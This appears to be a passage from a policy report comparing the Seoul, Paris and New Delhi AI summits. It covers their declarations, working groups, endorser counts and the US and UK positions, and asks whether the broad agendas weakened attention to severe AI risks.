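The statement lists 27 countries and the EU, while the leaders' declaration and its annex list ten countries and the EU. The hosts had invited only a small group to the leaders' session, so the gap doesn't mean that 17 governments rejected the leaders' texts. The same group had met Rishi Sunak on the second day at Bletchley. The ten countries and the EU also appear in the chair's statement on safety testing that the UK government issued there.

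The Bletchley Declaration is the better comparison for the ministers' text, since both were open to a wide group. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration, 25 also endorsed the Seoul statement. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement.

New Zealand's government is the only one of the five that gave something like a reason. It endorsed the Seoul statement first and joined the Bletchley Declaration five months later. Judith Collins, the technology minister, said then that the combination of the two texts "solidifies our focus on the responsible use of AI" and that she expected international meetings to produce "important safety standards and pressure", according to Inside Government's *NZ to join UK Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*. In a joint statement with South Korea, published by the Office of the President of the Republic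 of Korea, New Zealand said it "was pleased to support" the Seoul text.

The hosts' participant list, *AI Seoul Summit*, includes neither Brazil nor Ireland, and the hosts gave no reason for their absence. Ireland's absence matters less than it seems, because Ireland sits in the Council that had to approve the EU's endorsement. Brazil, which was chairing the G20 that year, has no such link to the text.

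China's case is different because its officials attended the meeting. Neither MLex nor Landi reported why it stayed out of the agreement. According to the British press release, at least one Chinese company was among the 16 that had made safety commitments the previous day. These companies promised to set risk thresholds for their own models. The Chinese government did not join the plan for governments to identify thresholds together.

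## Paris, February 2025: a larger summit and a disputed declaration

France held the third AI summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. About 150 people had attended the Bletchley Park summit, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The hosts named it the AI Action Summit, and the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) explains that France wanted to extend the discussion of AI beyond its risks.

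### Five themes and a leaders' text

The organisers divided the work into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. An envoy led each theme, alongside Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit. Severe risks, which had been the whole agenda at Bletchley, were now part of the trust theme. More than 800 people joined contact groups that met from the summer of 2024, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025). A steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions advised the hosts.

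Energy had no theme of its own, although more environmentally friendly AI was one of the summit's three objectives. France's ecological transition ministry led that work, and its labour ministry took charge of following up the results on jobs. In Seoul, the ministers who discussed energy and jobs had largely not been responsible for those subjects, so the French arrangement was better, at least for the host's own government.

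On 10 February, companies, researchers, artists and campaigners met government representatives at a large forum. The next day, 28 heads of state and government attended the summit's plenary. The main outcome document was a leaders' statement, and the summit produced no equivalent of the Seoul ministers' text.

Officials had again finished most of the wording beforehand. EU member states approved the Union's endorsement by a written vote that closed on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). At least one sentence changed after the vote. In the version that EU delegations received on 7 February (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025), participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final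 version they only "take notes of" discussions in international forums.

The mapping had been the main task of the working group on governance, in which 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months. Its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, described the work in their own text, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Some governments may have been unwilling to sign the result, and a statement by the co-chairs needed nobody else's approval.

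### What ministers did that week

The largest ministerial session took place on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. It brought together the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a 44-member forum that Canada and France proposed in 2018 and that now works within the OECD. The foreign ministers of France, Serbia and Slovakia were to open it, according to the Government of Serbia's *Đurić on visit to France*. France also invited ministers from 20 other states. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that Macron, the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented the conclusions.

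The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs called the session informal and listed its results as progress on enlarging the partnership and expressions of interest from seven countries, including Cambodia, Morocco and Rwanda. The ministry did not mention an outcome document. The contributions governments publicised were mostly about national plans. Latvia's minister, for example, intended to describe the creation of a national AI centre, according to *Minister Press Information* from the country's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development.

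UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, held a second ministerial session on AI governance. Ministers from Peru, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, the Philippines and other countries took part. *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025), from the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, describes the session as preparation for a forum in Thailand later that year. This session also seems to have produced no joint text.

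On 7 February 2025 the OECD launched the most concrete result of earlier ministerial work, a framework under which developers report what they do to apply the G7's Hiroshima code. G7 digital ministers had planned a way to monitor whether companies kept to the code in December 2023. France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, and a Japanese vice-minister were due to attend the launch event, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025).

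### What leaders agreed

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* has six paragraphs. In the final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, governments set six priorities for AI. They want it to be widely accessible; open and trustworthy; innovative without "market concentration"; good for workers; "sustainable for people and the planet"; and subject to better coordinated international governance.

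On energy, the participants wrote that they had discussed the subject "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". That overlooks Seoul, where ministers had discussed AI's threat to energy supplies with companies and academics in the room. They then listed what the discussion had led to:

- sharing knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable hardware, infrastructure and models
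- promoting an international discussion on AI and the environment
- welcoming an observatory on AI's energy impact at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data
- showcasing energy-friendly AI

Under the University of Toronto researchers' rules, none of this counts as a commitment, because the list describes what has already happened. The Seoul ministers had encouraged companies to consider their environmental footprint and to promote low-power chips, whereas the Paris text contains no request to companies about energy. Its advantage over the Seoul text is the observatory, which made someone responsible for continuing to measure the problem.

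The paragraph on safety has three sentences. In it, governments accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to "keep addressing" risks to information integrity and to "continue" work on transparency. The Toronto researchers would probably class both promises as low in ambition.

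The phrase "AI safety" occurs twice in the statement, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, and CSIS wrote that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The leaders don't mention weapons, loss of human control, model testing, safety institutes or risk thresholds, although the Seoul ministers had made this summit the deadline for proposals on thresholds. They also don't mention the first full International AI Safety Report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier and which Yoshua Bengio presented at side events.

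The declaration also omits the word "resilience". The leaders came closest to the Seoul hosts' idea of preparing society for AI when they recognized a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

### What France launched beside the statement

Agnès Pannier-Runacher, the ecological transition minister, announced the Coalition for Sustainable AI on 11 February. France started it with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *Lancement d’une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025) gives a total of 91 partners, including Nvidia, IBM, Baidu and Mistral AI. Ten governments supported the coalition: Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

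The coalition grew quickly, to nearly 140 partners and 14 countries by May, and later to over 200 members, according to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which joined it. Joining is easy, as the Coalition for Sustainable AI describes its members as organisations that wish to be "identified as potential contributors to initiatives" or to launch one. Panettieri (2025) noted in *Coalition for Sustainable AI Shows Promise* that the big AI companies and cloud providers were absent from the launch. The list of founding companies does not include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose decisions affect AI's electricity use far more than those of most members.

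Its most useful work may be on standards. Experts from three international standards bodies had been meeting since October 2024 to write a roadmap for measuring AI's environmental impact consistently. They proposed common indicators based on life-cycle analysis, which covers equipment from manufacture to disposal. Without a shared method, one company could count only the electricity a model uses to answer questions while another also counted training and chip manufacturing, and their figures would not be comparable. A government would need these measurements before it could limit AI's footprint.

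The IEA's observatory would collect regional estimates of data centres' electricity consumption and examples of AI making energy systems more efficient. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reported that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said the observatory would open on 10 April.

French policy on AI and the environment had conflicting aims. A position paper that the ecological transition ministry coordinated with 36 partners called for smaller, specialised models, to restrain the race toward ever larger ones. The same week, France announced €109 billion of investment in AI, including a campus backed by the United Arab Emirates with up to one gigawatt of computing capacity. Macron presented nuclear power as the answer, contrasting President Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". Nuclear electricity keeps carbon emissions low but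 does not address the consumption of water and rare metals, which the position paper also covered.

The leaders' statement also mentions the launch of a public interest AI platform with nine founding governments, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Germany. The platform became Current AI, a foundation with an initial €400 million for areas such as multilingual work, child protection and safety tools. Italy endorsed the statement but put on record that it did not yet have enough details to decide whether to join the platform.

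Smaller groups of governments agreed to two other texts that week. Twenty-seven countries endorsed a declaration on keeping human control of AI-enabled weapons, according to the European Union (2025). The leaders' statement covered only civil uses of AI. Canada and Japan also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights (Government of Canada, *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The convention is a treaty, so it will bind the countries that ratify it.

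### The American and British refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the statement. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that the American government gave no official reason. The best evidence of the government's thinking is therefore Vice President JD Vance's speech to the plenary on 11 February.

Vance came to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, according to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). His main argument was that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry as it was growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which he said made companies police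 "so-called misinformation", and its data protection law, which he said imposed heavy costs on small firms. Vance also said that AI would never replace human beings and would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He said the United States would work with partners but intended to keep its lead, and he warned them against authoritarian governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance.

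The Paris statement would not have regulated any American company, but some of its themes conflict with the speech, especially coordinating governance globally, acting on information integrity and avoiding market concentration in an industry that American firms lead. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

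The British government gave almost the opposite reason. Its spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson added that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives" in its national interest, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters.

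Britain's complaint about national security is fair. It had co-hosted a summit nine months earlier at which ministers named chemical and biological weapons, and the Paris text has nothing comparable. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, in line with that priority. Its complaint about governance is less convincing, because Britain had written the Bletchley Declaration, which was hardly clearer. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington, though it did not say so. It had no objection to the environmental agenda, since it backed the Coalition for Sustainable AI the same day.

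Press coverage concentrated on these two absences, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are also missing from the Paris list. All four had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, and a Philippine representative had attended the UNESCO session.

### Fifty-eight countries, or 61, or 64

Reports differ on how many governments endorsed the statement, largely because the French presidency published a faulty list. The first version of the list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries. Estonia appears twice, and fifteen entries are organisations, including the UN, the AI company Hugging Face, a European consumer group and the Paris university Sciences Po.

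The Élysée's French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 60 endorsers under the heading of signatory countries. It removes the duplicate entry for Estonia, adds Cambodia and drops every organisation except the EU and the African Union Commission. That leaves 58 countries, the same as in Canada's published list.

Higher figures soon followed. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed the figure of 61 to the Élysée, while CSIS used 61 for countries and regional blocs together. Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, or 63 in total. By May the French foreign ministry was citing 64 countries and international organisations. Some governments may have joined late, which the Élysée had said on the day was possible, but the ministry didn't publish the additional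 names. The best-supported count is 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

### Should these meetings be small or large?

The Paris summit renewed the argument over who should attend AI summits and what they should discuss. Many of the civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley thought France had wasted the occasion. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because the statement was vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. These critics argue that models had become much more capable since Bletchley and that only a few governments have frontier developers to regulate. In their view, those governments need time to agree on specific measures, and a summit with a thousand guests doesn't provide it.

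The argument for a broad summit is that countries without a frontier developer are still affected by AI, including through dependence on foreign technology. Agence Europe reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit, did not want the "global South" to be left behind. The signatories of the open letter before Bletchley had also wanted present harms on the agenda.

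The three main texts with wide endorsement allow a rough test of these claims.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| The two leading AI powers | United States and China | United States | China |
| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm, cybersecurity, biotechnology, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight, risk thresholds | None named |
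| Present concerns | Bias, privacy, disinformation | Privacy, digital divides, copyright | Market concentration, information integrity, digital divides |
| AI's own energy use | Absent | Companies should consider it | Discussion and an observatory |

In the table, the Paris declaration has the most endorsers and the least on severe risks. The hosts' wish to move beyond risks and the new American government's opposition to restrictions explain this at least as well as the number of participants does, so the table gives only limited support for holding a small meeting. A broad agenda need not crowd out safety, since the Seoul ministers also covered innovation, inclusivity, energy and jobs and still produced the most detailed passages on severe risks of the three texts. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul statement, 21 also endorsed the Paris one, so these endorsers were able to accept such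 language.

The argument that addressing severe risks requires the states that can act on them is stronger, but a small meeting doesn't guarantee that those states will agree. At Bletchley, both the United States and China endorsed a general declaration, but the more practical plans for testing models came from ten countries and the EU, without China. A small group of like-minded governments can therefore do useful technical work while leaving out one of the two countries where that work matters most.

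The broad summit in Paris brought real gains in participation. Senegal, South Africa, Uruguay and Cambodia endorsed a summit text for the first time, and governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America helped found the public interest platform. Including more of the affected countries did not produce a clearer account of how AI affects them, and the Paris statement covers present harms in some ways less fully than the Bletchley Declaration. It includes gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property, but the words "bias", "privacy" and "disinformation" don't appear. Leaders wrote that AI should have good effects on work but did not acknowledge that it might destroy jobs.

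In all three places, much of the practical work came from smaller groups that volunteered: the governments that agreed on testing at Bletchley, those that linked their safety institutes in Seoul, and the backers of the sustainability coalition and Current AI in Paris. Governments can use a large summit to recruit and publicise such groups, but it takes a great deal of preparation. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, and would rather concentrate on existing forums such as GPAI and on the UN's planned scientific panel. Moving the talks to the UN would end the arguments over invitations, because every member state has a seat there, but would make a small meeting on severe risks even harder to arrange.

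## New Delhi, February 2026: working groups and a text settled in advance

India held the fourth AI summit, which it named the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It had co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier. Singh and colleagues counted about 600,000 attendees, and 22 countries sent their head of state or government. Nobody could have negotiated a text in a crowd of that size, but India had arranged for the work to be done beforehand. Working groups spent months preparing documents, and officials settled the wording of the declaration more than a week before the leaders met.

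### Seven working groups

The organisers divided the summit's subject into seven themes, which they called chakras, and set up a working group for each. India chaired every group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. More than 100 countries took part in some way, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Kulkarni's *From Dialogue to Deployment* (2026) describes five separate groups of experts that wrote recommendations on subjects such as data and climate.

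The working groups wrote documents or planned projects, each with its own title. The declaration mentions ten of these, mostly in a sentence each, and governments could separately endorse some of the documents. The table shows the mentions and the endorsements. The last column uses Kulkarni's figures from April 2026.

| Theme in the declaration | Result of the working group | What the declaration's endorsers do | Separate endorsements |
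|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" | 22 countries |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI | "Take note" | None reported |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools for testing AI | "Recognize the development" | None reported |
| Secure and trusted AI | Guidance note on AI governance | "Recognize the development" | 22 countries |
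| Science | Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note" | None reported |
| Social empowerment | Platform for exchanging good practice | "Take note" | None reported |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling | "Take note" | 24 countries and organisations |
| Human capital | Playbook on workforce development | "Take note" | None reported |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | "Recognize" that the principles "would guide us" | 22 countries |
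| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | "Take note" | None reported |

Singh and colleagues give a higher figure of 25 for the charter, but they include international organisations.

France had also used working groups, but only the two co-chairs signed the final statement of its main group on governance. India reduced the risk of a similar outcome by asking governments only to "take note" of the groups' documents, a neutral phrase that a government could accept even if it disliked a document. India could then present a long list of results without asking every government to agree with any of them.

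### What ministers did at the summit

The Indian government expected more than 50 ministers from other countries. The third day opened with a session on what the working groups had produced after "several months deliberating", according to Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). The groups had already finished, so each minister mainly had to decide whether to add their country's name to the results.

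Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, spent the last days of the summit seeking signatories for its text. On Friday 20 February he had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News. TIME reported that few details of the text were public then. It was released late on Saturday, after most delegations had gone home, so journalists and campaigners could not ask ministers about the wording in New Delhi.

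The declaration's endorsers call themselves "the participants from countries and international organizations", without mentioning leaders or ministers. The Bletchley Declaration had a similar ambiguity, but it mattered less in New Delhi because neither leaders nor ministers changed the text.

### From "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons"

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) reports that only governments and international organisations belonged to the group. Ravindran said the chairs' debates were about mechanisms and wording, "never about the actual substance". The chairs agreed from the start that regulation should not hold back the spread of AI.

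The group met behind closed doors in Chennai on 11 December 2025, and members could also join online (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Companies were not members, but they had a chance to be heard at a public event the same day. The agenda for that event, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), listed panellists from Microsoft, Infosys and Anthropic, as well as one from Britain's AI Security Institute.

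One of the group's two projects was a shared collection of datasets, standard tests, software and advice for making AI safe. It was called the "AI Safety Commons" in the December agenda and the "Trusted AI Commons" in the draft declaration of 10 February, where it appeared under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". On 8 February the Press Information Bureau was still calling the theme "Safe and Trusted AI".

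It is not publicly known who asked for the change. The United States and the United Kingdom had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes during 2025, so either might have preferred "secure". India may also have changed the wording in advance to make an American endorsement more likely. The word "safety" disappeared from the declaration but remained in the working group's name.

The Commons is meant to help countries that have no testing institute of their own. Governments broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI, but many lack the tools and trained people to apply them, according to the framework document that CPPR's *India AI Summit* quotes. A health ministry that wants to use an American chatbot in rural clinics, for example, needs to know whether it gives safe advice in the local language. The Commons could direct the ministry to a suitable test if one exists, but it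 can't yet help much otherwise because, according to Ravindran, it had not received enough money to develop anything itself. India will host the Commons, and the OECD has agreed to list the Commons' contents alongside its own.

The other project was the guidance note on AI governance, for governments writing a national AI policy. The group started with a document that borrowed principles from India's guidelines, which a committee under Ravindran had drafted. It then revised the document over several rounds. The note identifies issues that a policy should cover, including regulation, access to computing power and training for officials, but it doesn't recommend particular rules. Ravindran said that almost none of its supporters would have endorsed a prescriptive version, and that a single set of rules wouldn't suit every country.

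This also makes the group's agreement less significant. Governments rarely dispute that a national policy should address accountability, and the note leaves each government to settle the contested questions of whom to hold accountable and what to forbid. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* makes a related criticism of the theme as a whole, arguing that technical tools are necessary but that trust in AI also depends on legal and political institutions.

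In the declaration, governments recognize the development of the Trusted AI Commons "as well as its voluntary guidance note". This is the only mention of the note, and it is misleading because "its" makes the note sound like instructions for using the Commons, without any indication that it concerns national AI policy.

### Resilience as AI that runs on limited resources

Pankaj Agarwal, the most senior civil servant in India's power ministry, chaired the group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency", with France as co-chair. He was responsible for electricity, unlike most of the ministers in Seoul.

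The group's mandate was to promote AI systems that work well "in low-resource environments", according to *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* by IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. IndiaAI argues there that large models need so much electricity and water that they are out of reach of many poorer countries. It proposes smaller models and more efficient computing, so that AI can "do more with less". The group planned to meet in Bengaluru in mid-January. Less than a month later, the draft declaration already named both of the group's documents.

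The longer of the two is the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026). The consultancy Dalberg supported the analysis, and governments and international organisations contributed in meetings and in writing. The group defines resilience as the ability of the whole system, including power supplies and public institutions, to cope with fast growth, adjust to change and stay useful. This is wider than the mandate's sense of resilience, which covers a small model that runs on a cheap phone. The group's definition also covers a power grid that can supply a huge data centre without failing.

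The group gives figures to show why the grid matters. A data centre built for AI uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction may use 20 times as much. The group expects data centres' total electricity use to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. A large data centre can also use up to five million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people.

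According to the group, two problems hinder resilient growth. The first is a shortage of clean, reliable electricity. Solar and wind power vary with the weather, data centres need power all the time, and companies are building data centres faster than clean supply can grow. Fossil fuels will therefore probably meet much of the extra demand in the near term. The second is that companies choose sites for their network connections and closeness to users, and some of those places are already short of water.

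Because countries differ in their resources and ambitions, the group describes four types and suggests a strategy for each:

- **AI-Energy Accelerators** can use demand from AI to attract investment in clean, constant power and better grids.
- **AI Scalers** have to expand within the infrastructure they already have, so they should concentrate on efficiency.
- **Clean Power Players** have plenty of low-carbon electricity and can host data centres that serve other countries.
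- **AI Foundation Builders** can start with small models made for particular tasks, and build up their own power supply and digital infrastructure over time.

The framework is useful because it doesn't assume that every country should build large data centres. Its weakness is that it describes possibilities without specifying a result to achieve, so a government could place itself in any of the four types without changing its plans.

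Twenty-two countries support the second document, the guiding principles. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *2026 New comers* (2026) quotes a passage from the principles on public procurement. Governments buy a lot of computing, so they could create a market for efficient chips and models by asking for them in tenders. In the principles, however, countries "are encouraged to consider" such policies. This wording does not commit them to adopting any, since a country can consider a policy and then reject it.

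The working group also supported a more practical project, the Resilient AI Challenge, an international competition in model compression. Compression means shrinking a model after training, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it needs less memory and electricity. The competition fits the group's original mandate well, but it may do less to reduce total energy use, since cheaper models usually attract more users.

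In Seoul, resilience meant society's ability to withstand problems such as disinformation and disruption to jobs. The New Delhi declaration uses "resilient" and "resilience" only for AI itself, its infrastructure or the "ecosystems" around it. Employment moved to the human capital theme, where governments discuss skills but not job losses, and the declaration does not mention disinformation.

One part of the playbook keeps the older meaning of resilience. The group notes that data centres are arriving in developing economies while governments are still trying to provide reliable electricity for clinics and schools, and it wants AI to grow in a way that protects these essential services. This would protect society, but only from AI's demand for power and water. The narrower definition has a practical advantage, because an electricity ministry can act on it and the Seoul ministers had produced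 little on their broader one. The Seoul hosts had also asked how a country should prepare for AI's effects on work and public debate, but none of New Delhi's documents on resilience addresses that question.

The Press Information Bureau expected India's data centre capacity to rise almost tenfold by 2030, from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment around the time of the summit. Singh and colleagues argue in one of their essays that India should build sustainability conditions into its policy now, because adding them after construction will be harder. The playbook would support such conditions, but endorsing the declaration doesn't require India to adopt them.

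### The draft of 10 February and the adopted text

On 10 February the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent member states a draft of the declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published the adopted text. The table lists every difference in wording, spelling and punctuation between the two texts, except the names that replaced the blanks at the end.

| Place | Draft of 10 February | Adopted text |
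|---|---|---|
| Opening | "from (number) countries* and international organizations" | "from countries and international organizations" |
| Preamble | "centered around" | "centred around" |
| Preamble | "In complimentarily with existing international and other initiatives" | "In complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" |
| Preamble | "we will work to fostering shared understanding" | "we will work to foster shared understanding" |
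| Science | No comma before "in order to accelerate" | A comma |
| Heading of the list | "Endorsing countries" | "Endorsing countries/international organizations" |

These are all minor edits, and none affects what governments promise. Dropping the number from the opening was sensible, since new endorsers would have made it wrong. At least one slip, "throughout the AI's lifecycle", survived the editing, which suggests that nobody reopened the paragraph on security to change anything else.

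The draft also describes the participants as having "gathered in New Delhi on 19 February 2026", nine days before they did, which is normal for a summit text. The wording was final at least six days before the summit opened, and nothing that ministers or leaders said there altered it. At Bletchley, by contrast, negotiators had softened several phrases in the final two weeks, and in Paris at least one sentence changed after EU governments had approved the text.

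Governments may still have negotiated the text. The Council's cover note calls the draft "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. No earlier version appears to be public, so there is no direct evidence of what governments asked for or gave up.

Some of the draft's wording probably came from bargaining, most clearly the new name for the safety theme. Governments also support open-source applications "and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", which sounds like a concession to countries whose leading companies keep their models closed. They promise in the preamble to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". The paragraph on security puts "industry-led voluntary measures" before "appropriate policy frameworks". But any of these phrases could have been in the first draft if the Indian officials who wrote it had guessed what other governments would want.

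### How the text won both Washington and Beijing

The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed this statement after refusing to endorse the Paris one a year earlier. China also endorsed it, as did governments hostile to each other, including Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran.

The declaration makes endorsement easy in three ways. First, it requires almost nothing of governments. In about two pages, "voluntary" occurs ten times, "non-binding" three times and "take note" six times. "Voluntary" and "non-binding" are legally unnecessary, because a declaration of this kind creates no legal duty. They serve a political purpose, since a minister criticised at home can point to them as proof that the government has accepted no outside control. "Committed" appears only in the last sentence, where governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The University of Toronto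 researchers would probably class that as low in ambition, if they counted it at all.

Second, governments left out the subjects they were most likely to disagree on. The Paris statement had covered market concentration and information integrity, both awkward for an American government that was defending its technology companies. Neither is in the New Delhi text, nor are the words "human rights", "climate", "transparency" or "risk". The absence of "risk" is more striking than that of "safety", because governments that prefer to talk about security or trust still normally acknowledge risks. The nearest phrase to "risk" is "potential security aspects".

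Third, the declaration has something for each of the large powers. Its language on innovation and industry suits the United States. The reference to national sovereignty suits China and Russia, which have long objected to outside interference in how they govern technology. India and other developing countries get a text about access to computing power, skills and public services.

Britain's endorsement is the hardest to explain from the wording. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement, which Britain had criticised as vague, and hardly more specific about national security. The British government may have changed its mind about what such texts are for. A simpler explanation is that it did not want to endorse a text that Washington rejected, which it would have had to do in Paris but not in New Delhi.

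The American delegation made clear that endorsing the declaration did not mean accepting international oversight. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised control of AI in a speech at the summit. He offered other countries American technology as the basis for their own AI systems. He said real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and that no country could realistically make everything itself.

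Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures for global governance. That fits both the speech and the endorsement. The United States also had commercial and strategic reasons to be friendly to India. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductors and other technology supplies, and American companies announced large investments in the country.

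### Eighty-eight, 89, 91 and 92

The number of endorsers kept growing after the summit, and most of the conflicting figures are correct for a particular day.

| Date | Endorsers | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | More than 70 | Vaishnaw's provisional figure |
| 21 February | 88 | First published total: 86 countries and two organisations |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 89 | Bangladesh joined |
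| 24 February | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined |
| Later | 92 | Colombia joined |

India's state broadcaster reported the figure of 88 on the evening the text came out, in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). Vaishnaw said it consisted of 86 countries and two organisations, according to *India AI Impact Summit* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Dawn reported 86 because it counted only countries.

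Sources use the figure 89 for both the total number of endorsers and the number of countries among them. A copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) names all three as new endorsers on 24 February, when the total was 91. Of those 91, 89 were countries, which explains the "89 countries and the EU" in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

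The latest list on the Ministry of External Affairs' site has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, so they have counted the two organisations twice. Nigeria and Turkey, which endorsed both the Bletchley and Seoul texts, are not on the list, and neither is South Africa, which endorsed the Paris statement.

### Did the breadth cost too much?

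Critics thought that India had weakened the text to get so many signatories. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors, and that none of it "made it to the official outcome". Nolan also noted that the declaration does not address the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few countries and companies, which worried many people at the summit.

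The companies' promises changed in the same direction. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to set limits on the risks of their models. In New Delhi, 13 companies agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Ravindran said two others had declined to sign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", but hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

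In the Indian reply, Kulkarni argues that governments with very different views on regulation could agree only because India changed the subject from AI's possible harms to its possible benefits, and that voluntary frameworks have to come before binding ones. Ravindran argues that in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education, opening with a tiny probability of human extinction is "not the right way to frame it". He also estimates that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions dealt with safety, trust and related matters.

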